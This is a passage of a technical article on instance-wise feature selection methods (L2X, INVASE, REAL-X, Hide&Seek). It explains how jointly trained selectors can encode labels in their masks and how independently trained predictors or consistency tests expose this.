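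How long this takes depends on the type of model. Bassan and colleagues classify two tasks: checking whether a given subset is sufficient, and deciding whether a sufficient subset of at most a given size exists.

| Model | Check, one instance | Check, all instances | Smallest, one instance | Smallest, all instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial |
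| Linear classifier | polynomial | coNP-complete | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Neural network | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | coNP-complete |

"Polynomial" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For an NP-complete problem, one can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a fast way to find one in general. For a coNP-complete problem, the same is true of a counterexample, such as two inputs that agree on the subset but get different outputs. The class $\Sigma_2^P$ is harder still, according to the standard conjectures, and covers searches in which even checking a candidate is a coNP problem. The row for decision trees also covers a more general kind of diagram, and the networks use ReLU units.

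For trees and neural networks, the smallest selection is harder to find for one instance than for the whole model, even though the global condition is more demanding. The smallest global selection is unique, so one can find it by testing the features one at a time. For a neural network, each test takes one call to a verification program, which proves or refutes statements about the network's outputs. For a single instance, every known method compares exponentially many subsets in the worst case.

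For linear classifiers, by contrast, selecting features is easier for one instance than for all instances. A linear classifier multiplies each feature's value by a weight, adds the results, and compares the total with a threshold. At one instance, we can easily compute how far each feature, if left free, could push the total towards the threshold. We then keep the features that could push it furthest, until the remaining features together cannot push it across. This method does not work over all instances. A feature with a tiny weight matters only if some combination of the other features brings the total very close to the threshold, and finding such a combination is a version of the subset-sum problem, a hard problem about choosing numbers that add up to a target.

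These are worst-case results, and the problem may be much easier for a particular network. Bassan and colleagues prove them for binary features, but note that many also hold for real-valued ones.

They also consider a softer requirement, based on the share of completions that keep the prediction. At $(1,1)$ in the AND example, keeping only the first switch preserves the output in half of the completions. For linear classifiers and neural networks, computing this share exactly is #P-complete, which places it in a class of counting problems that most theorists believe to be harder than everything in the table. It is equally hard for one instance and for the whole model. One can estimate the share to within a few percentage points by running the model on a few thousand random completions and counting how often the prediction stays the same, but such an estimate cannot prove that the share is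 exactly one.

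## Why accurate prediction does not show that the right features were selected

Exact search for a smallest sufficient subset is too slow for most neural networks, and it would have to be repeated for every instance. L2X and INVASE replace the search with a selector, a neural network that learns to return a mask for any instance. Once trained, the selector needs one pass per instance, whereas *Learning to Explain* reports that SHAP needs thousands of runs of the explained model. The correct masks are unknown, so the selector can't be trained on them. Both methods instead score a mask by how well a second network, the predictor, can predict the label from the features that the mask keeps.

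### Training a selector and a predictor together

Let $M$ be the mask that the selector returns for the instance $X$, and $|M|$ the number of features it keeps. The masked input $X \odot M$ has the values of those features and blanks everywhere else. L2X fixes a number $k$ and trains the selector and the predictor $q$ together to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q(Y \mid X \odot M)] \quad \text{subject to } |M| = k.$$

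INVASE sets no number, but adds a penalty $\lambda$ for each selected feature:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q(Y \mid X \odot M) + \lambda |M|].$$

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) treat L2X and INVASE as the same constrained problem. L2X limits the number of features selected, while INVASE penalizes each one.

Neural networks learn by small adjustments, which require the loss to change smoothly with the selector's parameters. Keeping or dropping a feature is a yes-or-no choice, so L2X uses a soft version of it during training. The selector gives each feature a weight, and a random draw based on these weights gives each feature a number, with one number close to 1 and the rest close to 0. L2X makes $k$ such draws, takes the largest number for each feature, and multiplies the feature's value by that number. After training, it drops the randomness and keeps the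 $k$ features with the largest weights.

INVASE keeps the selection step discrete. Its selector gives each feature a probability, and a random draw decides whether the feature stays. If the predictor does well with the resulting mask, training makes that mask more likely. Yoon and colleagues also include a third network, the baseline, which predicts from all the features. It makes the training signal less noisy and doesn't change which selector is best.

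Both methods use one predictor for all masks. *Learning to Explain* first defines a separate distribution $Q_S(y \mid x_S)$ for each subset $S$, then uses a single network to represent them all, because there are too many subsets to train a model for each. The subscript on $Q_S$ means that the prediction may depend on which features were selected as well as on their values.

### A test borrowed from global selection

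To check a selection, people compare the trained predictor with a model that uses all the features. If accuracy hardly drops, they conclude that the selector found the right features. Afchar and colleagues report that papers on these methods often offer this comparison as evidence. The proof of the similar certificate for global selection doesn't apply here, because it requires every row to have the same mask.

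Here the selector computes the mask from the whole instance, and the predictor receives the mask along with the selected values. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning Predictions*, point out that one can infer the mask exactly from the masked input, because the blanks show which features are missing.

Good prediction is much easier to achieve than sufficiency. Sufficiency requires all instances that share the selected values to have the same label, whereas perfect prediction requires this only of instances that also received the same mask. A selector can meet this weaker requirement by working out the label first and giving each label its own mask.

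Suppose a selector for the staircase returns only the window column when the lamp is on, and nothing when it is off. The predictor then predicts "on" whenever it receives a value for the window and "off" when it receives only blanks. It is right in all eight rows, with a log loss of zero. Under INVASE's objective, the average penalty is $\lambda/2$, compared with $2\lambda$ for selecting the two switches, so this solution scores better than the correct one. But the selection omits both switches, which the selector used to compute the answer, and includes only the window, which has nothing to do with the lamp.

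If every selection is sufficient, a good enough predictor using only the selected features can match the accuracy of the model that has all the features. An accuracy gap that remains after careful training is therefore evidence against the selection, but the absence of a gap is not evidence for it.

### Writing the label into the mask

Afchar and colleagues generalise this trick. They assume conditions that favour L2X: every instance has exactly one smallest sufficient subset, each of these subsets has $k$ features, and the user has set $k$ correctly. A predictor can then achieve the same loss from the true selection as from the full set of features. Yet they construct a selector and predictor that reach this loss without finding the true selection.

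1. Take a network that classifies instances from all their features, with the architecture of the selector.
2. Assign each of the $C$ classes to one of the first $C$ features, in any order.
3. Let the selector classify the instance and keep the feature assigned to the resulting class. To reach the required number, it also keeps the same $k-1$ other features every time.
4. Let the predictor check which of the first $C$ inputs is not blank, and return the class assigned to it.

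The selector and predictor together then predict exactly as well as the classifier inside the selector. In L2X's default implementation, that classifier can be as good as any the predictor's architecture could provide, so moving classification into the selector need not reduce accuracy. The predictor needs only two layers, with a number of neurons proportional to $C$, and it ignores inputs outside the code.

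There are $C!$ ways to assign the classes to the features, and all of them reach the same loss. For the ten digits, this gives 3,628,800 selectors, and none of them can be used to learn what the label depends on. The total is even higher, because the construction uses the first $C$ features only for convenience, and any other $C$ features would work.

The construction requires the predictor to distinguish selected features from blanks, which may not be possible for every dataset. L2X uses zero as its blank, so a selected feature whose value is zero looks the same as a blank. This is rarely a problem for continuous measurements, which are practically never exactly zero, but it can be for features that are either 0 or 1. Jethani and colleagues avoid the problem in their proofs by using a blank symbol that is not a possible value of any feature.

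In L2X, the meaningless selections score as well as the true one. Under INVASE's sparsity penalty, they can score better. INVASE does not require a fixed number of features, so the selector can drop the $k-1$ extra ones and keep only the feature that encodes the class. The penalty for this code is $\lambda$ per instance, while the penalty for the true selection is $k\lambda$, and the true selection predicts no better. The code therefore has a lower total loss whenever $k > 1$. Tuning $\lambda$ does not help, because raising it increases the code's advantage and lowering it reduces that advantage without reversing it.

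Jethani and colleagues prove that the best selector never keeps more than one feature if the features determine the label, there are no more classes than features, and the penalty grows with the number of selected features. They extend the argument to noisy labels, where the mask has to convey a probability instead of a class. The predictor stores a list of probabilities and uses the mask to look one up. Eleven features allow 2,048 masks, 12 of which keep at most one feature.

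### Four rows and three visible numbers

Oosterhuis and colleagues give a small example. Two independent features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is their sum. The table shows the selection and the labels that are possible for someone who knows the visible value but not why the selector chose to show it.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Label $y = x_1 + x_2$ | Visible to the predictor | Labels compatible with the visible value |
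|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | $x_1 = 1$ | 1 or 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | $x_2 = 1$ | 1 or 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | $x_2 = 0$ | 0 or 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | nothing | 0, 1 or 2 |

The selector hides five of the eight values (62.5%), and the predictor is always right. The correct selection hides none, because changing either feature always changes the sum. The visible values alone never determine the label, but each row produces a different masked input, so the predictor can learn which label goes with which input. The selector's choices even reveal the hidden values. In the second row, for example, $x_1$ must be 0, because this selector would have shown $x_1$ instead if both features had been 1.

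The selector can hide even more if only the label matters. It can show $x_1$ when the sum is 2, $x_2$ when it is 0, and nothing when it is 1. This hides 75% of the values, and prediction remains perfect.

Both codes work only if the blank differs from zero. If zeros fill the gaps, the last two rows of the table both become $(0,0)$, although their labels differ. The selector then has to keep every 1 to separate the labels, which leaves 50% of the values hidden and makes the masked input identical to the original row. The choice of filler therefore limits how much information the mask can convey, at least when features can take the value zero.

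### One pixel per digit

Jethani and colleagues showed that ordinary training can produce such a code. They trained L2X on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. They tried six values of $k$, from 1 to 200, and kept the smallest that gave accuracy within 5% of that achieved by a model using all the pixels. Choosing $k$ this way assumes that a selection is correct if it allows accurate prediction.

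With a single pixel selected per image ($k = 1$), L2X classified 96.0% of the test digits correctly, against 97.8% for the model given every pixel. Nobody could read a digit from one pixel, so the predictor was in effect receiving a position in the image that stood for a digit. In the usual format, black pixels are zero, the value L2X also gives to unselected pixels, so the selector would mostly have to pick a lit pixel whose position identifies the digit.

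They then gave the same pixels to a separate predictor, which had been trained on random masks and so could not have learned the code. Its accuracy was 11.4%, hardly better than guessing among ten digits.

The same experiment also included BASE-X, a jointly trained method with a sparsity penalty that Jethani and colleagues built for comparison. It reached 92.8% accuracy and marked some of the 1s and 7s by selecting very few pixels or none. INVASE reached 93.1% but selected much the same pixels for every digit, which Jethani and colleagues attributed to poor optimisation in high dimensions. Three methods with accuracies of at least 92.8% therefore made quite different kinds of selection, and their accuracies could not have distinguished them.

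### Rationales made of words

A selector can encode a prediction in far more ways when the input is text. *Learning to Explain* applied L2X to a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and kept ten words per review. A review of average length has 231 words, so there are about $10^{17}$ ways to choose ten, and encoding the predicted class takes only one bit. The predictor in this experiment averages numerical representations of the selected words, which discards their positions in the review, but the choice of words can still carry the code. For example, the selector could pick "the" and "of" for a positive review and "and" and "a" for a negative one.

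A reader would spot that code at once. A selector is much harder to catch if it classifies a mixed review as positive and then keeps only the words of praise, or classifies it as negative and keeps only the complaints. The rationale looks sensible because each selected word expresses an opinion, but the choice of words reveals the classification. Oosterhuis and colleagues credit Jacovi and Goldberg (2021) with finding that selections can support highly accurate predictions and still be clearly unfaithful as explanations.

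*Learning to Explain* evaluated its selected words with the original sentiment model rather than the jointly trained predictor, replacing the rest of each review with zeros. The original model existed before the selector, so it could not have learned to infer the answer from which words the selector chose. Its prediction from ten words matched its prediction from the full review in over 90% of cases. Paid workers who saw only the ten words agreed with the model's prediction in 84.4% of 500 reviews, slightly more than the 83.3% for people who read the whole text.

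These results make an arbitrary code like "the" and "of" very unlikely in this experiment, but they do not rule out one-sided quotation, which would influence both the model and the workers. People would probably agree with a verdict more often after reading only the words that support it, but the difference of 1.1 percentage points is too small to show this. With 500 reviews, chance alone could easily produce it.

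### Hiding the switch

A selection can also be right about every feature except one. Ellinson and colleagues call a feature a switch feature if it affects the outcome only through the range its value falls in. In their café example, temperature affects the outcome only through whether it is above or below 20°C.

A correct selector includes the temperature every day. Suppose we change it to leave the temperature out on warm days, and the predictor treats a blank temperature as "20°C or more". Cold days are unaffected. On warm days, the exact temperature makes no difference to profit, so the prediction is as good as before with one fewer feature selected.

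Ellinson and colleagues prove that this works for any switch. As long as the penalty is small enough for the intended selection to include every important feature, some selector and predictor pair omits the switch in one of its ranges and has a lower loss than the correct pair. The omission can occur in any one of the ranges, including the most probable, so the switch can be missing at a rate at least equal to that range's probability. In Syn4 to Syn6, the switch $X_{11}$ is negative half of the time, so this rate is 50%.

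A selector can often omit the switch entirely. At the café, hot chocolate matters only on cold days and iced coffee only on warm ones, so the list of selected drinks already reveals the weather. Jethani and colleagues prove that if each branch of a process uses a different set of features, the preferred optimum under a sparsity penalty never includes a feature whose only role is to choose the branch. Syn4 to Syn6 have this structure, so the best selector by INVASE's objective would never select $X_{11}$. The theorem of Ellinson and colleagues guarantees less, but it also covers cases in which both branches use the same features and the list doesn't reveal the branch.

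Jethani and colleagues give a medical example. A blood test for troponin, which measures injury to the heart, can determine which other evidence matters for a patient with chest pain. If the value is abnormal, doctors look at images of the heart, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector that leaves out the blood test would list the heart images or the X-ray, even though the test determined which of them mattered. Unlike the single pixel, this selection would look convincing, because everything on the list is relevant.

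### How often the switch goes missing

Ellinson and colleagues trained INVASE and L2X 20 times on each of Syn4, Syn5 and Syn6. INVASE selected the switch in about 51% of instances and L2X in about 58%, but these two figures are not equally strong evidence.

INVASE missed almost no needed features other than the switch. It found between 83% and 90% of the features each instance needed. When Ellinson and colleagues added the switch by hand wherever INVASE had left it out, the share rose to at least 99.8% on all three tasks.

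The figure for L2X is much harder to interpret. L2X had to choose five of eleven features, so a random choice would include the switch 45% of the time. On Syn4, L2X found only 44% of the features that the instances needed, which is no better than chance. Because L2X had barely learned to select features, its figure is weak evidence about whether it hides switches.

A further run with a million training rows instead of 10,000 is more revealing. Suppose a selector finds every feature that matters, except that it hides the switch on one side of zero. One can calculate the share of needed features that it would find, averaged over the instances, and compare this with the results of Ellinson and colleagues:

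| Task | Expected if hidden when $X_{11} < 0$ | Expected if hidden when $X_{11} \geq 0$ | INVASE, a million rows | L2X, a million rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn4 | 83% | 90% | 90% | 83% |
| Syn5 | 83% | 90% | 84% | 90% |
| Syn6 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 91% |

Every result is within one percentage point of an expected value. The share of unnecessary features among L2X's selections also fits. Hiding the switch on the side that the table suggests would make that share 30%, 30% and 10% on the three tasks, and the results were 32%, 29% and 9%. These are single runs, and other mistakes could produce the same averages, but so many coincidences would be surprising. With a hundred times more data, INVASE still missed about as many features, while L2X improved greatly, apparently until it missed only the switch.

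Jethani and colleagues had earlier measured mostly lower rates on the same three tasks. INVASE selected the switch in 41%, 47% and 38% of instances on Syn4, Syn5 and Syn6, and L2X in 24%, 31% and 62%. They chose $k$ for L2X by accuracy, which gave four features on Syn4 and Syn5. Half of the instances in these tasks need five features, so four are enough for them only by leaving out the switch. A random choice of four features would include the switch 36% of the time, and L2X selected it less often than that on both tasks. On Syn6, where they chose five features, L2X selected the switch more often than chance.

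INVASE usually left out the switch, the most widely needed feature, but this could not be seen from its accuracy. On Syn4, INVASE predicted 71.3% of labels correctly. REAL-X, whose predictor learns from random masks, selected the switch in every instance and predicted 70.1%. INVASE was also more accurate on Syn6, and the two were practically equal on Syn5. Anyone who chose between these methods by accuracy would therefore have preferred INVASE.

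### Where training stops short of the optimum

The proofs describe the lowest possible loss, which training may never reach. Ellinson and colleagues stress that theirs is an existence result, since a network can get stuck in a local minimum before it learns the trick. Jethani and colleagues say that INVASE selects the switch at all because optimisation is incomplete.

Results also vary widely between runs. Ellinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with correlated features, at ten levels of correlation from 0 to 0.9, with one run per task and level. Averaged over the three tasks, INVASE's selection rate for the switch ranged from 6% to 84%. The 6% result is close to the optimum predicted by the theory of Jethani and colleagues, at which the switch is never selected.

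There is less evidence from training for complete codes, in which the selected features have nothing to do with the label. The single pixel is the clearest case. Afchar and colleagues also report that in their experiments INVASE predicted well while returning very sparse masks that followed the labels and were unrelated to the true selection. They give no figures for how often this happened.

In other experiments, joint training did not end in a complete code. *Learning to Explain* also used L2X on images of the digits 3 and 8, where it kept 4 of 49 square patches. The original classifier gave the same answer from these patches as from the full image in 95.8% of cases. Because that classifier had no part in training the selector, an arbitrary code could not have achieved this. The task was easier for the selector than the one with single pixels, because four patches can show the strokes that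 distinguish a 3 from an 8.

INVASE's results on Syn1 are even more informative, because a code would have had a lower loss there. The label's probability depends on $X_1$ and $X_2$. The 12 masks with at most one feature could represent 12 levels of that probability, which would predict the label nearly as well as the exact value. Such a code would select at most one feature per instance instead of two, so its loss would be lower than the true selection's unless the penalty were tiny. Yet in the median of the 20 runs by Ellinson and colleagues, INVASE selected only $X_1$ and $X_2$.

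A likely explanation is that a complete code lowers the loss only after both networks have learned it. Early in training the masks are close to random, so the predictor can improve only by using the feature values it receives, and this rewards the selector for keeping informative features. Training can more easily learn to hide a switch, because that takes one small change to a solution that already works. If this is right, INVASE found the correct features on Syn1 because its training did not reach the lowest loss, and a better optimiser might not have selected them.

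## Testing selections with a predictor that cannot read the mask

A code in the mask works only if the predictor has learned the code by training alongside the selector. Jethani and colleagues therefore train the predictor on masks that no selector chose. The predictor's accuracy is then much better evidence about a selection, although it tests a weaker condition than the one Afchar and colleagues define.

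### Training on random masks

REAL-X trains in two stages. In the first, the predictor learns to predict the label from training instances under random masks, which keep each feature with probability one half. In the second, the predictor is fixed. The selector proposes masks, the predictor makes predictions from the features they keep, and training adjusts the selector to lower the log loss plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each selected feature. This is INVASE's objective, except that the predictor cannot adapt to the selector.

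The first stage works because the mask is chosen at random, independently of the instance. The training cases in which the mask keeps the subset $S$ are therefore a random sample of the data, so among those that share the values $x_S$, each label is about as common as it is among all instances with those values. This makes $p(y \mid x_S)$ the prediction with the lowest expected log loss for every $S$. The predictor can still see which features are missing, but that never helped it predict the label in training, so it has not learned to use the mask as evidence about the label.

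### What a code costs

Suppose that the fixed predictor returns exactly $p(y \mid x_S)$. At an instance $x$, the label follows the distribution $p(y \mid x)$, so the expected log loss from showing $S$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log p(Y \mid x_S) \mid X = x] = H(Y \mid X = x) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x_S)\big).$$

The first term is the noise in the label at $x$, which does not depend on $S$. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative and is zero only if the distributions are the same, so the loss at $x$ is lowest exactly when $p(y \mid x_S) = p(y \mid x)$. Ellinson and colleagues use the same identity, averaged over instances, to justify training on the log loss.

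The staircase code from the previous section now fails. Its selector showed the window when the lamp was on and nothing when the lamp was off. The fixed predictor assigns 50% to each outcome in both cases, for a loss of one bit per row. Selecting the two switches still brings the loss to zero. This correct selection has the lowest total as long as $\lambda$ is below half a bit. Above that, selecting nothing has the lowest total.

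Hiding a switch feature also increases the fixed predictor's loss. Take an instance of Syn4 in which $X_{11}$ is positive and $X_3$ to $X_6$ are all zero, so that the label is 1 with probability 0.98. If the selector shows $X_3$ to $X_6$ but hides $X_{11}$, a jointly trained predictor can infer the branch from which features are shown. The fixed predictor must average over both branches, and given only $X_3$ to $X_6$, the label on the other branch is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Its predicted probability of label 1 therefore drops to 0.74. The expected loss rises from 0.13 to 0.46 bits, so showing $X_{11}$ is better unless the penalty $\lambda$ for doing so exceeds 0.33 bits.

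An exact predictor of this kind also makes it possible again to certify selections by their average loss, much as in global selection. If the average loss from the selected features equals the best loss achievable from all features, the divergence is zero on average. Since it is never negative, it must be zero at every instance that can occur. However, this certifies only that $p(y \mid x_S)$ matches $p(y \mid x)$, not that $y$ has the same probability under every completion of $x_S$. In the earlier example with probabilities 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, using an exact predictor would still favour the empty selection at $(0,1)$, where the average happens to be right.

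### Scoring the selections of other methods

Jethani and colleagues use the same idea to evaluate selections from any source. Their separate predictor, EVAL-X, is trained on random masks and then given the features a method selected. EVAL-X classified only 11.4% of digits correctly from the single pixels L2X selected. The table shows each method's accuracy when measured by its own predictor and by EVAL-X, on the digits and on chest X-rays.

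| Method | Digits, own predictor | Digits, EVAL-X | X-rays, own predictor | X-rays, EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% | 75.0% | 70.3% |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% | 74.3% | 52.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% | 74.3% | 51.7% |

In the second experiment, Jethani and colleagues used 5,600 X-rays from a public collection, about half showing an enlarged heart and half normal. The methods selected square blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. With their own predictors, all four methods came within four percentage points of the 78.0% accuracy that a model achieved with the whole image. With EVAL-X, three of them did little better than random guessing. The test set had only 300 images, so the order of those three is not meaningful, but the 16-point gap between REAL-X and the next method is too large to attribute to chance.

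Two radiologists also ranked the four selections for each of 50 X-rays by whether they showed enough to make the diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, BASE-X 2.29, INVASE 2.85 and L2X 3.57. REAL-X was also the best method under EVAL-X, but the radiologists' judgement does not depend on how a neural network behaves under masking.

On the synthetic tasks, EVAL-X gives less decisive results. INVASE's accuracy on Syn4 falls from 71.3% to 66.8%, while REAL-X's falls from 70.1% to 68.6%, so REAL-X now scores higher. But BASE-X scores 68.5% and L2X 68.4%, although they selected the switch in only 35% and 24% of instances, against 100% for REAL-X. With 10,000 test cases, accuracy gaps this small cannot distinguish REAL-X from the other two. The area under the ROC curve (the chance that the predictor scores a random positive case above a random negative one) separates them somewhat better,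 at 0.774 for REAL-X, 0.762 for BASE-X and 0.742 for L2X.

REAL-X makes a different mistake by selecting unnecessary features. On Syn4 it found 98.4% of the features the instances needed, but 10.7% of the features it selected were unnecessary, compared with 1.3% for INVASE. Jethani and colleagues attribute this slight excess to requiring the predictor to work with random selections.

REAL-X's accuracy also drops by 7.1 percentage points on the digits when EVAL-X replaces its predictor. Both networks learned from random masks, so they would give the same predictions if both were exact. The selector trained only with REAL-X's predictor, and it probably learned to favour masks on which that predictor's errors helped. Selections therefore need to be evaluated with a separately trained predictor, even when the method's own predictor cannot learn a code.

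A high EVAL-X score doesn't rule out a selector that works out the label and then shows only the evidence for it. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports that some explanations built to encode labels pass the test, and Oosterhuis and colleagues also think EVAL-X leaves the underlying problem unsolved.

### One predictor for every mask

These tests depend on how closely a trained network approximates $p(y \mid x_S)$. With 11 features there are 2,048 masks, so one pass over 10,000 training rows covers each mask about five times. With 784 pixels there are about $10^{236}$ masks, far too many for training to cover. Ellinson and colleagues name this as a weakness of REAL-X.

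The coin flips also mostly produce medium-sized masks. On the digits they keep 392 pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 14, so the predictor practically never trains on a mask with fewer than 300 pixels, let alone one. EVAL-X's 11.4% on L2X's pixels is the accuracy of answering "1" every time, because 1,135 of the 10,000 test images show a 1. The score is rightly low, but it does not show that EVAL-X had learned the correct probabilities for single pixels. Ellinson and colleagues found that REAL-X quickly lost predictive accuracy as they raised $\lambda$ and the masks became sparser, and they suspect the same mismatch between the random training masks and the sparse selected ones.

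One remedy is to vary how much the masks hide. During training, *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) draws a masking rate uniformly between 0 and 1, then hides each feature with that probability. This makes every number of visible features, from none to all, equally likely. For the digits, about 6.5% of the masks would keep 50 pixels or fewer. The network also receives the mask as a separate input, which is harmless because a random mask carries no information about the label. Training still covers only a tiny fraction of the possible subsets, so the predictor has to generalise to the rest.

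Another approach is to fill the gaps with random draws, run an ordinary predictor on each completed input, and average the outputs, which avoids the need for a predictor that handles incomplete inputs. If the draws come from the true distribution of the missing features given $x_S$, and the ordinary predictor returns $p(y \mid x)$ exactly, the average is $p(y \mid x_S)$. Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability as statistical inference*, call this multiple imputation. They show that L2X, INVASE and REAL-X fit one statistical framework and that all three fill the gaps with zeros. In their experiments, which included new datasets with known answers, multiple imputation led to more reasonable selections. The difficulty now lies in building a model that can generate the missing features for any subset.

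### Random values instead of blanks

Hide&Seek, the method of Ellinson and colleagues, also fills the gaps with random draws, but trains the selector and predictor together. The selector, a network named Hide, gives each feature a number $m_j$ between 0 and 1. The predictor, named Seek, receives

$$z = m \odot x + (1 - m) \odot \hat{x},$$

where $\hat{x}$ contains random replacement values and $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature. If $m_j = 1$ the feature's value passes unchanged, if $m_j = 0$ a random value takes its place, and if $m_j = 0.7$ the predictor receives 70% of the real value plus 30% of the random one. No step involves a yes-or-no choice, so ordinary gradient training can adjust both networks at once. Afterwards, a feature counts as selected if $m_j$ exceeds 0.5.

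The loss includes a penalty on the average of the $m_j$. The penalty's weight grows with the square of the elapsed training time, so that the networks learn to predict before they have to be sparse. Averaged over Syn1 to Syn6, Hide&Seek found 98% of the needed features with this schedule, but 78% when the weight grew in proportion to time.

No constant blank value shows the predictor which features were replaced. Ellinson and colleagues also offer a guarantee for an idealised version in which every $m_j$ is 0 or 1 and the replacements come from the conditional distribution $p(x_{\text{rest}} \mid x_S)$. They argue that $z$ then has the same distribution as a real instance, so the predictor cannot distinguish real values from replaced ones.

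Their proof treats $S$ as fixed, but a selector chooses $S$ based on the instance, so the conclusion can fail. Suppose a lamp has a single switch, which is up half of the time, and the selector shows it only when it is up. When the switch is down, the random replacement is "up" or "down" with equal probability. The predictor receives "up" in three quarters of all cases instead of half, and whenever it receives "down", the switch is down. It can therefore predict with certainty that the lamp is off in half of the cases where the selector showed nothing. With a blank it could do so in all of them, so the random draws weaken the code but don't eliminate it. The guarantee holds if the choice of mask depends only on the values of the features it keeps, which is the condition that Oosterhuis and colleagues derive for selections that carry no extra information.

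The working version of Hide&Seek differs from the ideal in two more ways. First, the masks are fractional. For a feature with a standard normal distribution, an equal blend of the real and random values has half the original variance, so a predictor could in principle infer something about the mask from how widely the inputs vary. A feature with $m_j = 0.4$ also counts as unselected, although the predictor still receives a diluted version of its value. This seems not to have mattered much in the synthetic tasks, since Ellinson and colleagues report that the learned masks closely follow the formulas.

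Second, conditional draws are hard to produce, so each replacement is drawn from the feature's own distribution, independently of the other features, by shuffling each column of the training data. In Syn1 to Syn6 the features are independent, so these draws are also conditional draws. Over 20 runs on each of Syn4, Syn5 and Syn6, Hide&Seek selected the switch in a median of 100% of instances, compared with roughly half for INVASE.

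### Correlated features

Independent draws are riskier when features are correlated, because they create combinations that never occur, such as a staircase switch that is neither up nor down, and the predictor can then detect that something is missing. Two continuous columns that nearly duplicate each other, such as a client's bills in consecutive months, would let the selector signal the label more reliably. It could keep both bills for one label and hide both for the other, and the predictor would only have to check whether they match. Ellinson and colleagues argue that this is much harder to learn than what a blank means, since the predictor must first learn how the features normally vary together.

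Their runs with equally correlated features support this for the switch. Averaged over Syn4 to Syn6, Hide&Seek selected the switch in at least 99.4% of instances at every level of correlation, and REAL-X in at least 96.7%. At a correlation of 0.9, a random replacement often stands out from the real values, so the predictor could have detected which values were replaced, but it apparently did not learn to do so.

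To approximate conditional draws more closely, Ellinson and colleagues also tried knockoffs, synthetic copies of the features designed to preserve their correlations. These did no better. On the original tasks the results were nearly the same except on Syn6, where the share of needed features found fell from 98% to 89%. The defining property of knockoffs holds only for subsets fixed in advance, and Ellinson and colleagues acknowledge that it fails when a selector chooses the subset from the data.

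Real features were a harder test. Ellinson and colleagues took the records of 30,000 credit card clients and generated labels from the Syn formulas, with age as the switch and mostly bill and payment amounts as the other features. The table gives the median F1 score over 20 runs. F1 combines the share of needed features that a method selects with the share of its selected features that are needed, and a perfect score is 100.

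| Task | Hide&Seek | INVASE | REAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | 99 | 100 | 86 |
| Syn2 | 67 | 100 | 59 |
| Syn3 | 100 | 99 | 69 |
| Syn4 | 74 | 57 | 62 |
| Syn5 | 81 | 74 | 66 |
| Syn6 | 71 | 62 | 52 |

Hide&Seek did best on the three tasks with a switch, but 28% to 39% of the features it selected on them were unnecessary. On Syn2, where the label depends on four consecutive monthly bills, it found only 67% of the needed features, while INVASE made no mistakes. Bills from neighbouring months contain much the same information, so one can easily substitute for another, but this cannot fully explain the missed features because INVASE was tested on the same bills. Independent draws may be the cause, since they produce clients whose bills jump wildly from month to month, but the two methods differ in too many other respects to be sure.

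Predictive performance would not have revealed the problem. On Syn2, Hide&Seek had a higher area under the ROC curve (0.885) than INVASE (0.863), even though INVASE selected exactly the right features.

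## Two properties every correct selection must have

The checks so far all measure how well some predictor does with the selected features. Afchar and colleagues also derive two properties of sufficient subsets that involve no predictor. Both have one-line proofs, and together they suggest a test that doesn't require knowing the correct selection. The test catches many bad selections, but it can also reject a correct one.

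### What sufficiency carries over to other instances

The paper opens with a picture of five points in three dimensions, each coloured blue or red. Two of them, A and B, have $x_1 = 1$ and are blue. The other three have $x_1 = 0$ and do not all share a colour. Someone who knows only that $x_1 = 1$ can tell that the point is blue, but not whether it is A or B. The subset $\{1\}$ is therefore sufficient at both A and B.

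Afchar and colleagues call this complementary dependence. If $I$ is sufficient at an instance, it is sufficient at every instance with the same values on $I$:

$$x \in A_I \ \text{ and } \ x'_I = x_I \implies x' \in A_I.$$

This holds because sufficiency at $x$ means that all instances with the values $x_I$ have the same label. Since $x'$ also has these values, sufficiency at $x'$ is the same condition.

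The earlier argument about unions already relied on the second property, dependence hierarchy, which is that adding features to a sufficient subset leaves it sufficient:

$$I \subseteq J \implies A_I \subseteq A_J.$$

Instances that agree with $x$ on $J$ also agree with it on $I$, so they share one label.

Both properties concern whether a subset is sufficient, not which smallest sufficient subset is selected. The lamp with two switches in series is on only when both are up. The first switch is sufficient at $(0,1)$, so it must also be sufficient at $(0,0)$. But a correct selection at $(0,0)$ may instead return the second switch, which is not sufficient at $(0,1)$. The hierarchy also allows two sufficient subsets of one instance to be disjoint, as $\{1\}$ and $\{2\}$ are at $(0,0)$.

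### A test without an answer key

Let $S(c)$ be the subset that some method returns for the instance $c$. In the test of Afchar and colleagues, the method passes at $c$ if

$$S(c') \subseteq S(c) \quad \text{for every } c' \text{ that agrees with } c \text{ on } S(c).$$

If $S(c)$ is sufficient at $c$, complementary dependence makes it sufficient at $c'$ as well, so the selection at $c'$ should not need any features outside $S(c)$. The test compares only instances and masks, so it does not require the correct selections or the labels.

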